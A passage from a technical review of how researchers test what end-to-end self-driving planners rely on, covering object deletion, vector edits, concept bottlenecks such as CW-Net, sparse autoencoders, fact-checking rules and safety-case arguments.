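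The van would get the same score whether the planner had learned to slow down for parked vans or the van's indicator was flashing because it was about to pull out. Guo and colleagues report no test that distinguishes these cases on SparseDrive, so the 1.63 flagged objects per frame are better described as having influence that their boxes do not explain.

The queries flagged by the audit are therefore also good places to look for leakage, which can affect the plan most clearly where a vector has more influence than its box would justify. An engineer could replace the flagged van's vector with one from another parked van that has the same box but no pedestrian behind it. If the planner still slows down, it is probably reacting to parked vans in general. If it speeds up as much as it did after the deletion, it was probably using something specific to the first van's vector.

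Errors in the box could also cause the audit to flag the planner for responding correctly. If the decoder assigns zero sideways speed to a car that is cutting in, the physics score will treat the car as staying in its lane, even though the vector may still contain evidence of the movement. The audit cannot cover objects that the detector misses entirely, because they have no query.

### Shifting forecasts in three driving policies

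Jeon and colleagues edited vectors instead of deleting them. They studied one policy trained by behaviour cloning, one trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in a simulator), and SMART, a network that forecasts the movements of many vehicles together. These networks mix their inputs through attention, so a vehicle's vector can also contain information about nearby vehicles and the road. It cannot contain information about an indicator light or a pedestrian's gaze, because the networks receive no camera images.

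To change the forecast for a vehicle, they shift its vector by the average of their probe's directions for one, two, three and four seconds ahead. They then decode the self-driving car's plan with a second probe. The table shows how often the decoded plan changed as intended.

| Policy | Forecast altered to test the plan's response | Mistaken forecast corrected | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
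| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The success rate was just over 60% for each policy. This suggests that information about where other vehicles are going affects how the network represents its own plan. The evidence would be stronger with a success rate for random edits, but Jeon and colleagues show only a few examples. In some the plan stayed the same, and in another it became a zigzag, so a random edit can also change the plan.

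The probe for other vehicles was also weak. In the behaviour-cloning policy, its F1 score, which combines how many positions it finds with how often it is right, was below 10%. That was better than a probe trained on the raw inputs, but such a low score leaves doubt about whether the edit direction represents a vehicle's future position or something loosely associated with it. The probe for the car's own plan scored above 50%.

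The type of edit made a large difference. With behaviour cloning, the decoded plan took a new route in 20 of 23 cases but sped up in only 4 of 15. The coarse grid may explain some of the failures. Each cell is 12.5 metres wide, and a car driving 2 metres per second faster is only 8 metres further along after four seconds, so its decoded position may stay in the same cell. But the grid cannot explain all of them, because the reinforcement-learning policy sped up in 11 of 16 cases and SMART in 13 of 18.

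The behaviour-cloning and reinforcement-learning policies output only the car's next action, so the measured four-second plan comes from a probe. The edit may therefore have changed the probe's output without changing the controls. Measuring the next action directly, or letting the simulated car drive on after the edit, would show whether the controls changed.

Jeon and colleagues removed all other vehicles from 10,000 simulated scenes and measured how the policies drove. The car went off the road more often and made less progress towards its goal, although an empty road should be easier. Training on more scenes reduced the effect. The researchers suspect that the policies partly use other vehicles as a shortcut. For instance, a policy might use other cars to judge where the lane goes, even though it also receives the map. But empty roads are rare in the training data, so the policies may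 have driven badly simply because the scenes were unfamiliar.

They also looked at simulated collisions without editing anything. The probe's signal for the area close to the car became strong only in the last second before impact, which they consider too late to avoid the crash. A collision-warning display based on this probe would have had the same delay.

### Switching off the inputs of a simulated planner

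An earlier Baidu study, *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), compared readable inputs with BEV features in a single planner. The planner is part of DriveInsight, a network trained in the CARLA simulator. It receives BEV features computed from cameras and a laser scanner. It also receives the true positions of obstacles, the state of traffic lights, a map and other structured information directly from the simulator.

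They set one input at a time to zero and let the network drive.

| Input set to zero | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.30 |
| BEV features | 51.66 |
| Obstacle list | 94.86 |
| Map | 94.55 |
| Stop signs | 94.91 |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 |
| Current speed | 88.61 |
| Detailed route | 20.64 |
| Target point on the route | 32.64 |

Zeros are less of a problem here than in SparseDrive because Li, Li and colleagues randomly masked some inputs during training, so the planner had learned to drive with inputs missing.

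The obstacle list was correct and easy to read, but removing it hardly affected the driving. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that the list is insignificant. The planner could probably get the obstacles' positions from the BEV features, so the result shows that the list was unnecessary while those features were present. They would have had to remove both the list and the features to find out whether the planner used the list at all.

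But the list was a poor substitute for the BEV features. When Li, Li and colleagues masked parts of the BEV grid, the car became more likely to hit obstacles, even though their true positions were still in the list. Displaying the obstacle list would have shown the scene correctly, but not the information the planner mainly relied on.

Traffic lights gave the opposite result. Removing their state almost halved the driving score, and changing a green light to red in the structured input made the car brake before the stop line. The BEV features evidently did not give the planner usable information about the light's colour. A readable value can therefore control a planner that also receives dense features, if those features do not supply the same information.

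Changing only the detailed route or only the target point given to the planner did not redirect the car. Changing both did, even when the new route led towards the edge of the road. Yet removing either input ruined the driving.

The edits to lights and routes are demonstrations on one planner in a simulator, without success rates. The planner also received true structured values, which a network on the road would have to predict.

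### Erasing objects from camera images

Erasing a car from the camera images changes every representation computed from them, so it tests the whole chain from camera to plan, while editing a query tests part of the interface. If erasing the car doesn't change the planned path, perception may have missed the car, or the planner may have ignored it.

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, used a generative image model to erase one object at a time from 210 nuScenes scenes and fill in the background. They gave the resulting 3,062 edited images to Alpamayo 1, which uses a language model to process images and a separate network to turn the language model's internal vectors into a path.

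Removing a bus moved the planned path by an average of 0.66 metres, removing a traffic light by 0.48 metres, and removing a car by 0.35 metres. Removing a red light moved it more than removing a green one (0.76 metres against 0.23), which suggests that the network responds to the meaning of the light. But in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket, and the rankings of individual objects were unstable. When Panda and colleagues repeated the test with different random seeds, only 39.7% of the objects in a scene's top three stayed there.

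The test set-up may account for some of these oddities. Panda and colleagues blanked all the cameras except the front one and used a single still image, so the network lacked its normal field of view and could not see movement. Larger objects tended to have larger effects, perhaps because they matter more or because erasing them changes more of the image. Filling in an equally large patch of empty road would help to distinguish these explanations. About 49% of the removals moved the network's best path closer to the human driver's, which is roughly what one would expect if the changes were unrelated to driving quality.

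Panda and colleagues also measured how much each removal changed the vector at the point where the language model passes information to the path network. In 16.9% of removals, the vector changed by less than its median amount but the path's accuracy changed by more than its median amount. This share would be 25% if the two changes were unrelated and zero if they always went together.

They suggest that in these cases the information reached the path network by another route. They also found that the path network can greatly amplify small differences, so a small change in the vector might have been enough to change the path. Overwriting that vector with its value from the unedited scene would test this. If the path still changed, the information must have taken another route.

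Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used stronger controls. They studied networks that write a short explanation before they plan a path. When the explanation named an object as important, they removed that object from every frame and camera view. Five people rated the candidate editing methods, and the researchers chose one that also removes shadows and reflections. They discarded images with obvious flaws.

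After the removals, the new explanations no longer mentioned the missing object, but the path did not always match them. Manalu and colleagues also edited the explanations directly, which tests a human-readable intermediate output without changing the scene. Rewording an explanation can move the path even if the explanation's meaning stays the same, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase from the effect of each edit and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

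Alpamayo-1.5 has the same basic design as Alpamayo-R1 but was trained further. Replacing its stated decision with a different one moved its path 0.64 metres more than paraphrasing the decision did, which was about a fifth of the effect of blanking its cameras. In another network, ORION, replacing the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Even without edits, Alpamayo-1.5's path went to the side stated in its explanation in only 71 of 155 cases. An explanation can evidently describe the objects in the scene accurately and still be unreliable about the path.

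Image edits can also separate the effect of the scene from that of ego status. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) changed a traffic light in the image from green to red while keeping the car's past motion and route command fixed. Their planner's path changed from driving on to stopping, which the past motion cannot explain.

An engineer could compare the effects of an image edit and a query edit in the same frame. Suppose that erasing a car from the images moves the planned path by two metres, while deleting only its query moves the path by 0.3 metres. The plan depends on the car, but most of the car's effect remains when its query is deleted. The engineer could then delete the BEV features around the car to see whether they account for the remaining effect.

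### Attention and object removal in PlanT 2.0

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested how well attention weights identify the objects that affect a plan. They used PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives object boxes and a map of the road layout instead of camera images. Removing an object from the scene means deleting its box from the input, and the planner has no separate BEV grid of camera features from which to recover it.

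They removed objects one at a time from more than 80,000 scenes in the CARLA simulator and measured the change in planned speed and path. They first had to find out how much the plan varies for no good reason, because PlanT 2.0's output depends slightly on the order in which it receives the objects. In 1% of cases, reordering them changed the speed by more than 2 metres per second, and in 1% it moved the path by more than 1.5 metres. They used these values as thresholds:

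R = max(Δv / 2.0, Δpath / 1.5)

Δv is the change in planned speed in metres per second, and Δpath is the average movement of the path in metres. An object counts as relevant if R is greater than 1. This cutoff avoids mistaking an effect of ordering for an effect of the object, but it also excludes real effects below the thresholds. If removing a cyclist raises the planned speed by 1.5 metres per second without changing the path, R is 0.75 and the cyclist counts as irrelevant.

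Removing one object at a time can also miss redundant causes. If two pedestrians are crossing together, the car may still stop when either one is removed. The test would then count both as irrelevant, even though the car would not have stopped at an empty crossing.

Attention was a poor substitute for removing objects. The most sensitive method found 98.3% of the relevant objects on straight roads with one lane in each direction, but just under half in more complex scenes with two relevant objects. With a stricter setting, when the method selected a single object, that object was relevant in only 25% to 52% of cases, depending on the type of road. The method often chose the vehicle directly ahead, even when a vehicle crossing the car's path mattered more.

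Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that this tendency comes from training, because PlanT 2.0 learned from a program that adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead. Their result also weakens the evidence from UniAD's attention to cars that its tracker had missed.

### Comparison of the experiments

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they measured | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | One object vector at a time in SparseDrive, set to zero with the planner's memory cleared | Change in the planned path | The planner uses object vectors, but the test does not separate bad habits from useful information missing from the box |
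| Jeon and colleagues, vector edits | A vehicle's vector, shifted along a probe's directions, in three policies without cameras | The car's plan, as read by another probe | Information related to forecasts affects the internal plan, but the effect on driving is unknown |
| Jeon and colleagues, vehicle removal | Vehicles in the simulated scene | Progress and how often the car left the road | Driving depends on the presence of other vehicles, possibly because empty roads are unfamiliar |
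| Li, Li and colleagues | Each planner input in turn, set to zero or edited by hand | Driving score and behaviour in a simulator | A correct obstacle list can be almost unnecessary when the planner also has BEV features, while a traffic-light value can control the car |
| Panda and colleagues | One object at a time, erased from a still image for Alpamayo 1 | Change in the average planned path | The whole network responds to objects, but rankings of single objects are unreliable |
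| Manalu and colleagues | Objects in the camera images, and the written explanation | Change in the path and the new explanation | The path may depend only weakly on an explanation that describes the scene correctly |
| Lusvarghi and Gozalvez | One object at a time, removed from PlanT 2.0's input | Change in planned speed and path, compared with attention | Attention weights often pick objects that do not affect the plan and miss ones that do |

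## Planners built or explained with named concepts

Deleting or editing a vector can show what a trained planner relies on, but only in the scenes that researchers test. Some groups have instead tried to determine this in advance by designing the planner to choose its path from values that people can name. Others name a planner's internal features after training.

### CW-Net

CW-Net (concept-wrapper network) is the closest thing to a concept bottleneck that has driven a real car. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues built it around an existing planner trained on 80 hours of human driving, as described in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024). The team came from MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional. *Nature* published a later version of the work in September 2026.

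The original planner receives a list of road users, a map and a route from a separate perception system, not camera images. One network turns this scene into a vector, and another proposes several candidate paths. A third combines the scene vector with each candidate i to give a vector zᵢ. A reward layer then converts zᵢ into a score, which is higher for paths that resemble human driving, and the car follows the path with the highest score.

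CW-Net replaces the reward layer with two new layers:

cᵢ = C(zᵢ), r′ᵢ = R′(cᵢ)

C is a concept classifier that computes a probability for each of several types of scene, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". R′ is a new reward layer that takes only these probabilities as input. A screen in the car displays the probabilities for the chosen path as percentages.

Training changes only C and R′. One loss compares the concept probabilities with scene-type labels, and the other compares the path R′ ranks highest with the path the original planner chose. This is joint training, as in Koh and colleagues' bird models, except that the network learns to match the original planner's choices instead of correct answers.

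In closed-loop simulation, CW-Net drove almost exactly as the original planner did, differing by less than 1% on every measure. On average, it detected 77% of the true cases of a concept, but only 23% of its positive predictions were correct.

### Road tests and the user study

Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net on a closed course and a private lot, with a safety driver at the wheel. The car repeatedly stopped just before a pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver assumed the zone was the cause, but the screen showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from the parked vehicles, the probability fell and the car set off again.

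At another spot the car always braked beside a traffic cone. The probability of the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, with nearly the same concept and speed curves.

The most useful result was that the probability of "close to cyclist" never reached 1%, even though the car stopped reliably for a cyclist. The driver noticed this and began to engage self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. Separate safety rules overrode it. Without the display of concept probabilities, the safe stops would have looked like evidence that the planner could handle cyclists.

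An online study with 120 people recreated these events. Half saw CW-Net's concepts and half saw a generic explanation, and all rated their agreement with the driver's mistaken first guess. The average rating was 3.37 with the concepts and 5.46 without, a large difference. This shows that the concepts can help people reject a wrong explanation, which is easier than predicting what the car will do next. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, larger online studies with scenes from Las Vegas did find that people made better predictions. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* adds that the project's web page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept and that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages.

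### The limits of causal faithfulness

Kenny and colleagues call these explanations "causally faithful" because the reward depends only on the concepts. Tomov (2026), a co-author at Motional, makes a stronger claim in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*: "If the car brakes, it’s because a given concept triggered it". The cyclist test is a counterexample because the safety rules, not a concept, stopped the car.

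The planner guarantees that two candidate paths with the same concept probabilities get the same reward, whatever else their vectors contain. But nothing in the design limits a probability to the information its name suggests. CW-Net combines soft concepts with joint training, as did the X-ray models in which Margeloiu and colleagues found the most leakage. Its training encourages leakage in the same way, because any information about the original planner's preferences that C can encode in the probabilities reduces the second loss.

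Some of this leakage is hard to avoid because the labels describe the scene. "Approaching stopped vehicle", for example, has the same true value for every candidate path. If true labels replaced the predicted probabilities, all the paths would get the same reward and the planner would have no basis for choosing one. Its choice must therefore depend on differences between candidates that the scene labels do not record.

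Suppose a path that brakes gets 0.80 for "approaching stopped vehicle" and a path that continues gets 0.76. The reward layer might choose to brake because of that 0.04 gap, but the driver sees only "80%" for the chosen path, not the gap or its cause. The gap could reflect a real difference between the paths, since a path that ends near a parked van fits "close to another vehicle" better than one that keeps its distance. It could also encode which path the original planner would have chosen.

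The test results are consistent with leakage but don't prove it. A planner that chose its path from concepts with 23% precision would probably drive worse than the original, and CW-Net did not. However, the new reward layer may have learned to compensate for consistent mistakes, and in easy scenes most of the candidate paths may be good enough.

The road tests also do not show whether the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" caused the car to stop. Removing the cone showed only that the cone was not the cause. A direct test would hold the concept at zero for every candidate and check whether the car drove on. In the test with the parked vehicles, which used a variant of the network, moving the car changed the scene as well as the concept's probability. The restart therefore does not show that this concept had caused the stop, although Kenny and colleagues take it as confirmation of the displayed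 explanation.

Even a set of concepts free of leakage would explain only the choice among candidate paths, because the planner proposes those paths before it computes any concepts. If every proposed path stops behind a double-parked van, the concepts can influence which of them the car takes, but they cannot explain why none goes around the van.

### Concept Gridlock, an early case

An earlier model took its concepts from written sentences. For *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2023), the researchers collected 643 short descriptions of traffic scenes, some from the language model GPT-3.5 and some from the captions in nuScenes. They used CLIP, a network that turns both images and text into vectors, to calculate how similar each video frame was to each sentence:

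sim(x, s) = g(x)·g(s) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(s)‖)

where g(x) is the vector for the image and g(s) the vector for the sentence. A second network received the 643 similarity scores for a series of frames and predicted the steering angle or the distance to the vehicle ahead. It did not plan a path.

The model has a large side channel. Besides the scores, the second network receives the car's past speed and steering and the past distance to the vehicle ahead, which is one of the quantities it has to predict. The table gives the network's average error in predicting that distance with different descriptions of the image.

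| Image information | Highway driving (comma2k19) | City driving (nuScenes) |
|---|---|---|
| All 643 sentence scores | 0.97 m | 4.21 m |
| 100 scores chosen at random | 0.22 m | 0.51 m |
| 48 scores chosen at random | 1.15 m | 0.02 m |
| Unlabelled CLIP features | 7.95 m | 5.46 m |
| Unlabelled features from a standard image network (ResNet) | 3.79 m | 26.5 m |

Echterhoff and colleagues conclude that concepts can perform comparably to unlabelled features. On the highway data, this was true for distance but not for steering, where the error was 0.7 with concepts and 0.03 with ResNet features. They attribute the better results of smaller concept sets to the larger sets containing near-duplicate sentences and details too fine to see in small images.

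The best city result was accurate to within two centimetres, but similarity to 48 random sentences cannot give that precision, especially with images of 224 by 224 pixels. Most of the accuracy probably came from the past distances, or from chance in a small test set, since the team used only 250 scenes and kept a tenth of them for testing.

The full set of scores may not be much of a bottleneck. Each score is a fixed weighted sum of the 512 numbers in a CLIP image vector, after the vector is scaled to length one. If the 643 sentences are varied enough, one could recover the whole scaled vector from the scores by solving linear equations. The scores would then contain all the information in the original vector except its length, including information that none of the sentences mention.

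Human raters saw each short video with its three most frequent concepts and checked whether these sentences fitted the scene. By majority vote, at least one concept was correct in 94% of the nuScenes clips and 90% of the highway clips, but individual raters judged all three correct only 23% and 19% of the time.

### Finding features after training

A sparse autoencoder looks for nameable features in a network that has already been trained. A single number in an internal vector often responds to several unrelated things, such as wet roads and parked lorries, so naming the numbers one by one rarely works. The autoencoder instead rewrites each vector x as a sum of a few directions from a learned list:

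z = E(x), x ≈ Dz

Each column of D is one direction, or feature, and z records how active each feature is. Training, which uses no labels, reduces the reconstruction error ‖x − Dz‖², while a rule such as "keep only the k largest values" forces most of z to be zero. A researcher then looks at the scenes in which a feature is most active and tries to name what they have in common. Another MIT News article describes a way to turn such features into a concept bottleneck model, using a language model to name them.

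In *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), Motzkus and Bernhard applied this method to GTRS, a planner that scores many candidate paths. They inserted an autoencoder with 256 features just before the scoring stage, so the planner scored each path from the reconstructed vector. Some features had fairly clear meanings. One was active at yellow road markings in left turns, and several responded to a car ahead, depending on its distance, type and colour. Other features had no clear meaning.

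The features for a car ahead also affected the part of GTRS that predicts whether a path obeys traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that the planner learned this shortcut because a car close in front often indicates a junction. A display of correctly placed cars and lights would not reveal this form of causal confusion.

They then set three features to zero in every scene, without retraining. The main NAVSIM score, EPDMS, combines checks for collisions, road boundaries, driving direction and traffic lights with measures such as progress and comfort. The score rose from 0.496 to 0.593 on a scale from 0 to 1. The unmodified planner, without an autoencoder, had scored 0.524. Compliance with the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875, while progress along the route fell from 0.638 to 0.538.

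The gain shows that the features influence the plan, but it is weaker evidence of what they mean. The researchers chose one feature because it had a negative influence on several parts of the score, and the other two because they were closely correlated with it. They did not identify what any of the three represented or suppress three random features for comparison. The car also made less progress, so some of the improvement may have come from more cautious driving, which a general penalty on long paths might also produce.

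Inserting an autoencoder can change the planner's score considerably, even if nobody suppresses a feature. Motzkus and Bernhard tried five sizes of the same type of autoencoder, and the planner scored between 0.418 and 0.552. The autoencoder with the lowest score still reproduced 98% of the variation in the planner's vectors. The missing 2% evidently mattered for driving, so a list of features can reconstruct the vectors accurately and still omit something the planner needs.

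### Steering single features

Gagvani and colleagues increased features instead of suppressing them. Their planner combines the front camera image, the car's past motion and the route command into one vector of 384 numbers, then proposes and scores 50 paths. The autoencoder's features fell into four main groups, which matched slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. Identifying the route command from these groups gave the correct answer in 98.3% of scenes.

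The route command is one of the planner's inputs, so finding it in the vector is little evidence of how the planner uses the scene. The team ran 9,000 images with every combination of three commands and two motion histories. The command and motion history, separately or together, accounted for about 67% of the variation in the features. The remaining third involved the image, mostly in combination with the other inputs.

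The researchers steered the planner by raising one feature, decoding the result into a new vector and rerunning the remaining stages. The best feature for braking increased it by about 0.7 standard deviations and had a consistent effect in all 64 scenes tested. Most features would give weaker results, because this one was the best of 340 and was tested in the scenes where it was naturally most active. It also belonged to the group for fast straight driving, so someone who named it after its group would probably not have called it a braking feature.

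A more general comparison found the same weak link between what activates a feature and what the feature does. The researchers edited images to add red lights, stop signs or pedestrians, and recorded how each feature responded. They then directly increased each of the most responsive features and measured braking. The two effects had the same sign in 61% of cases, against about 50% by chance, and their correlation was only 0.172. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) describes similar unreliability in language models and tries to predict a feature's side effects before it is steered.

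Gagvani and colleagues also used the autoencoder's features to correct the planner's scores. Adding a small network that took these features as input reduced the average error of the chosen path by 3.44%. The reduction was 2.74% when the network received the original vector instead, and 2.86% when it used an encoder of the same size trained from scratch. Most of the improvement therefore came from the added network rather than the autoencoder's features. All these tests were open-loop, so they do not show how the car would drive with a feature raised.

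### Checking paths against stated facts

*Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, November 2026) keeps the named values outside the planner. The study used Drive-JEPA, an end-to-end planner that proposes and scores 32 paths, without changing its weights. A separate vision-language model wrote a fact sheet for each scene. The sheet lists the traffic light's colour, the distance to the stop line, the gap to the vehicle ahead, the free width on each side, the positions and speeds of other road users, and the distance the car can travel before it must stop.

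A fixed rule then compares every candidate path with the sheet. It rejects a path that

- leaves the stated free width by more than half a metre,
- comes within half a metre of a stated road user,
- enters an oncoming lane,
- crosses the stop line at a red light, or
- runs more than three metres past the stated free distance.

If S(F) is the set of paths that break none of the facts F, and sₖ is the planner's own score for path k, the car follows

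π_F = argmax sₖ over k in S(F)

If no path remains, the car follows the planner's original choice. SparseDrive's final step also rules out paths that would lead to a collision according to its forecasts, but in this system each rejection is based on a written fact.

The researchers tested the rule on navhard, a difficult part of NAVSIM that also includes simulated situations following the recorded ones. They used two controls, one of which took its facts from a different scene. The other, the matched control, changed the path in the same frames as the fact check, but switched to the planner's next-best path without using the facts. The table gives EPDMS on a scale from 0 to 100.

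| Use of the facts | Score | Compared with | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| Rule, model's facts | 43.6 | No check | +2.4 | +0.1 to +4.7 |
| Rule, model's facts | 43.6 | Facts from another scene | +3.5 | +1.0 to +5.9 |
| Rule, model's facts | 43.6 | Matched control | +2.0 | −0.1 to +4.2 |
| Rule, exact facts | 45.6 | No check | +4.4 | +2.4 to +6.4 |
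| Rule, exact facts | 45.6 | Matched control | +3.6 | +1.7 to +5.6 |
| Input to a learned path ranker | 35.5 | Same ranker without facts | −1.1 | −2.9 to +0.6 |
| Input to a retrained planner head | 39.4 | Same head without facts | −1.4 | −3.4 to +0.6 |

The comparison with the matched control matters most, because almost any change might help in scenes where the planner was about to fail. The 2.0-point margin could still be due to chance. The control is also demanding because the facts still determine which frames it changes, so the comparison tests only whether the facts lead to a better replacement path.

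The exact facts came from the map and from annotated road users, which a car on the road would not have. With these facts, the margin was 3.6 points and clearly above zero, so correct facts can help this planner. Replacing the model's facts with exact ones resembles correcting the concepts in a concept bottleneck model. This correction added 2.0 points, but the interval for that gain also included zero.

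Many of the facts the model reported were wrong. On real images, it missed about a third of red lights and reported a clear road in a fifth of the scenes where the car had to stop. The rule changed the path in 1,221 of the 5,912 navhard frames, but the simulator confirmed the stated reason in only 40% of those 1,221. More training made the facts about lights, stop lines and distant vehicles more accurate, yet the gain over using no check fell from 2.4 to 1.2 points.

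Wrong facts may sometimes have helped by making the car stop earlier. In a stronger system built around the same planner, Jain and colleagues used only the stated free distance, which limited how far the car could travel. This raised the score by 3.7 points on 344 scenes from the easier benchmark where the original planner failed a safety check, and lowered it by 2.1 points on all the others. In the difficult scenes, distances taken from other scenes worked about as well as the model's own. Components that received no facts accounted for nearly all of the system's improvement, raising the navhard score from 41.2 to 51.8.

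The two learned components show that a planner can rely on facts without driving better. Removing the facts changed the path ranker's choice in more than a third of frames, but when it had the facts, only about half of the paths it chose were consistent with the sheet. Both components scored below the unmodified planner even without facts, so a better design might still benefit from the facts.

### Guarantees and open questions in each design

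| Design | Guaranteed by construction | Left to testing |
|---|---|---|
| CW-Net | The planner ranks its candidate paths using only the concept probabilities | Whether each probability carries only what its name suggests, and whether the planner or a backup rule controlled the car |
| Concept Gridlock | Image information reaches the prediction only through sentence scores | Whether the scores match the sentences, and how much the prediction depends on past speed, steering and distance |
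| Sparse autoencoder inserted in a planner | Later stages receive only a combination of the listed features | What the features mean, and what else changes when someone edits one |
| Rule that checks stated facts | Every change to the path follows from a specific stated fact | Whether the fact is true, and whether the change makes driving safer |

The rule offers the clearest guarantee, but only for the paths it changes. It changed nothing in almost four fifths of the navhard frames, and the fact sheet gives no reason for the planner's choices in those frames. CW-Net displays concepts for every choice, but it is much less certain what the numbers mean.

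The designs also differ when a hazard is not one of the named items. If a mattress lies in the lane and neither the concepts nor the fact sheet covers debris, the rule would not reject a path over it. Drive-JEPA could still avoid the mattress because the planner keeps its own image features. CW-Net's reward layer could favour a path around the mattress only if the perception system had detected it and the concept probabilities contained some information about it. That information would be leakage. It would make the car safer, but the screen would show a percentage for a different concept.

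## What accurate intermediate outputs can support in a safety argument

A developer who wants to put a planner on the road has to argue that it is safe. This argument, called a safety case, is a set of claims with evidence for each. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies safety cases to end-to-end driving and adds defeaters, which are explicit reasons why a claim might be false. Accurate boxes are tempting evidence because engineers can measure their accuracy on recorded drives.

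Getting from accurate boxes to a safe plan takes four premises:

1. The decoded outputs are right.
2. The plan responds properly to what they describe.
3. The plan does not respond dangerously to anything else.
4. All of this remains true in new conditions.

Detection scores are evidence only that the outputs are right. The other premises need different evidence, and each has its own defeaters.

### Evidence and defeaters

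Accuracy matters most when the planner depends on decoded values. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tested three controllers in 54 simulated scenarios. All 54 ended safely with true observations, but only nine did with a learned perception module.

An average accuracy score can hide errors that matter for safety. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) compares two predicted boxes for the same truck. The more dangerous one places the truck too far away and leaves part of it uncovered, so a planner could treat occupied road as free.

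Better detections can make a plan worse. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) reports the effect of switching two rule-based planners to a detector that uses more compute. The switch made one planner's safety score worse in 44% of the situations where it changed the score. The other planner's score changed in only 5 of 1,440 situations.

Deleting queries and erasing objects can show that a plan responds to other road users, but not that it responds well enough. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) improved the response without changing perception. They worked with SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, a planner that scores several candidate paths and follows the best. For each model, they generated 50 scenes in which another vehicle threatens to hit the car, then retrained only the planning part on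 these scenes and ordinary driving.

In NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that stages likely collisions, the new version of SparseDrive had a collision rate of 12.2%, down from 28.0%, and the new version of DiffusionDrive had a rate of 19.2%, down from 37.5%. Given the same images, the old and new versions of each network detect the same objects, so measuring detection accuracy could not identify the safer version.

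It is harder to show that a plan does not respond dangerously to anything else, because the possible influences are unlimited. Experiments have found planners that depend heavily on the car's own speed, but a test that finds no problem covers only the influences it tested. The audit by Guo and colleagues also depends on the network's own boxes being right. A developer cannot ban all other influences, because labels leave out things that a careful driver needs.

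New conditions can undermine any of the other premises. Seyam and colleagues cite results from Challenger, a set of generated videos with cut-ins and sudden lane changes, on which planners' collision rates were up to 26 times those on nuScenes. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that UniAD's collision rate was 0.97% in simulated snow. Adapting the network during the test lowered the rate to 0.84%, which reversed only about a fifth of the increase caused by the snow.

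Accuracy may also be lowest in the scenes that developers have tested least. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking system, the stated free distance was correct to within two metres in nine out of ten common scene groups but only about half of the rare ones.

### Right and wrong displays, right and wrong plans

The display and the plan can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. Seyam and colleagues counted each combination for the original DiffusionDrive in NeuroNCAP. They treated the threatening vehicle as detected if the network found it at least half the time while it was 5 to 35 metres away.

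| | No collision | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle detected | 65.3% | 27.8% |
| Vehicle missed | 5.7% | 1.2% |

Even when the display and the plan are both correct, the plan may not depend on what the display shows. For example, the display might show a pedestrian crossing in front of a car as it stops at a red light, but the car would have stopped without the pedestrian.

The most common failure by far was a correct display with a wrong plan. About 96% of the collisions involved a detected vehicle, and Seyam and colleagues conclude that planning is the bottleneck. Their definition of detection is lenient, though, because a vehicle could count as detected even if the network lost it just before impact or forecast its movement wrongly.

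A stricter test is whether another planner can avoid the crash when given the same perception outputs. The textbook planner in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* avoided the crash in 17% of the runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car. The two studies used different networks and simulators, and the textbook planner's failures don't prove that perception was at fault. The true share of crashes caused by planning could therefore be well above 17% but still far below 96%.

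*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on ordinary nuScenes recordings. It counted a plan as a collision if it came within a metre of another road user. For UniAD, VAD, SparseDrive and a fourth planner, GenAD, 71% to 85% of these collisions involved a detected object and 11% to 21% an undetected one.

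A car may brake correctly near a pedestrian who never appears on its display. The planner may have found evidence of the pedestrian in the BEV features, it may have braked because of the junction, or a separate safety rule may have stopped the car, as happened with CW-Net and the cyclist. Erasing the pedestrian from the images would help show whether the pedestrian was the reason. The stop is evidence of safe driving in that scene, but the missing pedestrian shows that the display can omit things that matter for safety.

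DiffusionDrive crashed less often when it missed the vehicle (17% of those runs) than when it detected it (30%). Most of the missed vehicles were stationary, and DiffusionDrive usually avoided stationary vehicles whether it detected them or not, so the overall rates do not mean that detection is harmful. In head-on encounters, it crashed more often when it missed the vehicle (79% of those runs) than when it detected it (56%).

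When both the display and the plan are wrong, better perception might prevent the crash, but only if the planner would respond to the corrected scene. The total risk has two parts:

risk = (1 − q)·a + q·b

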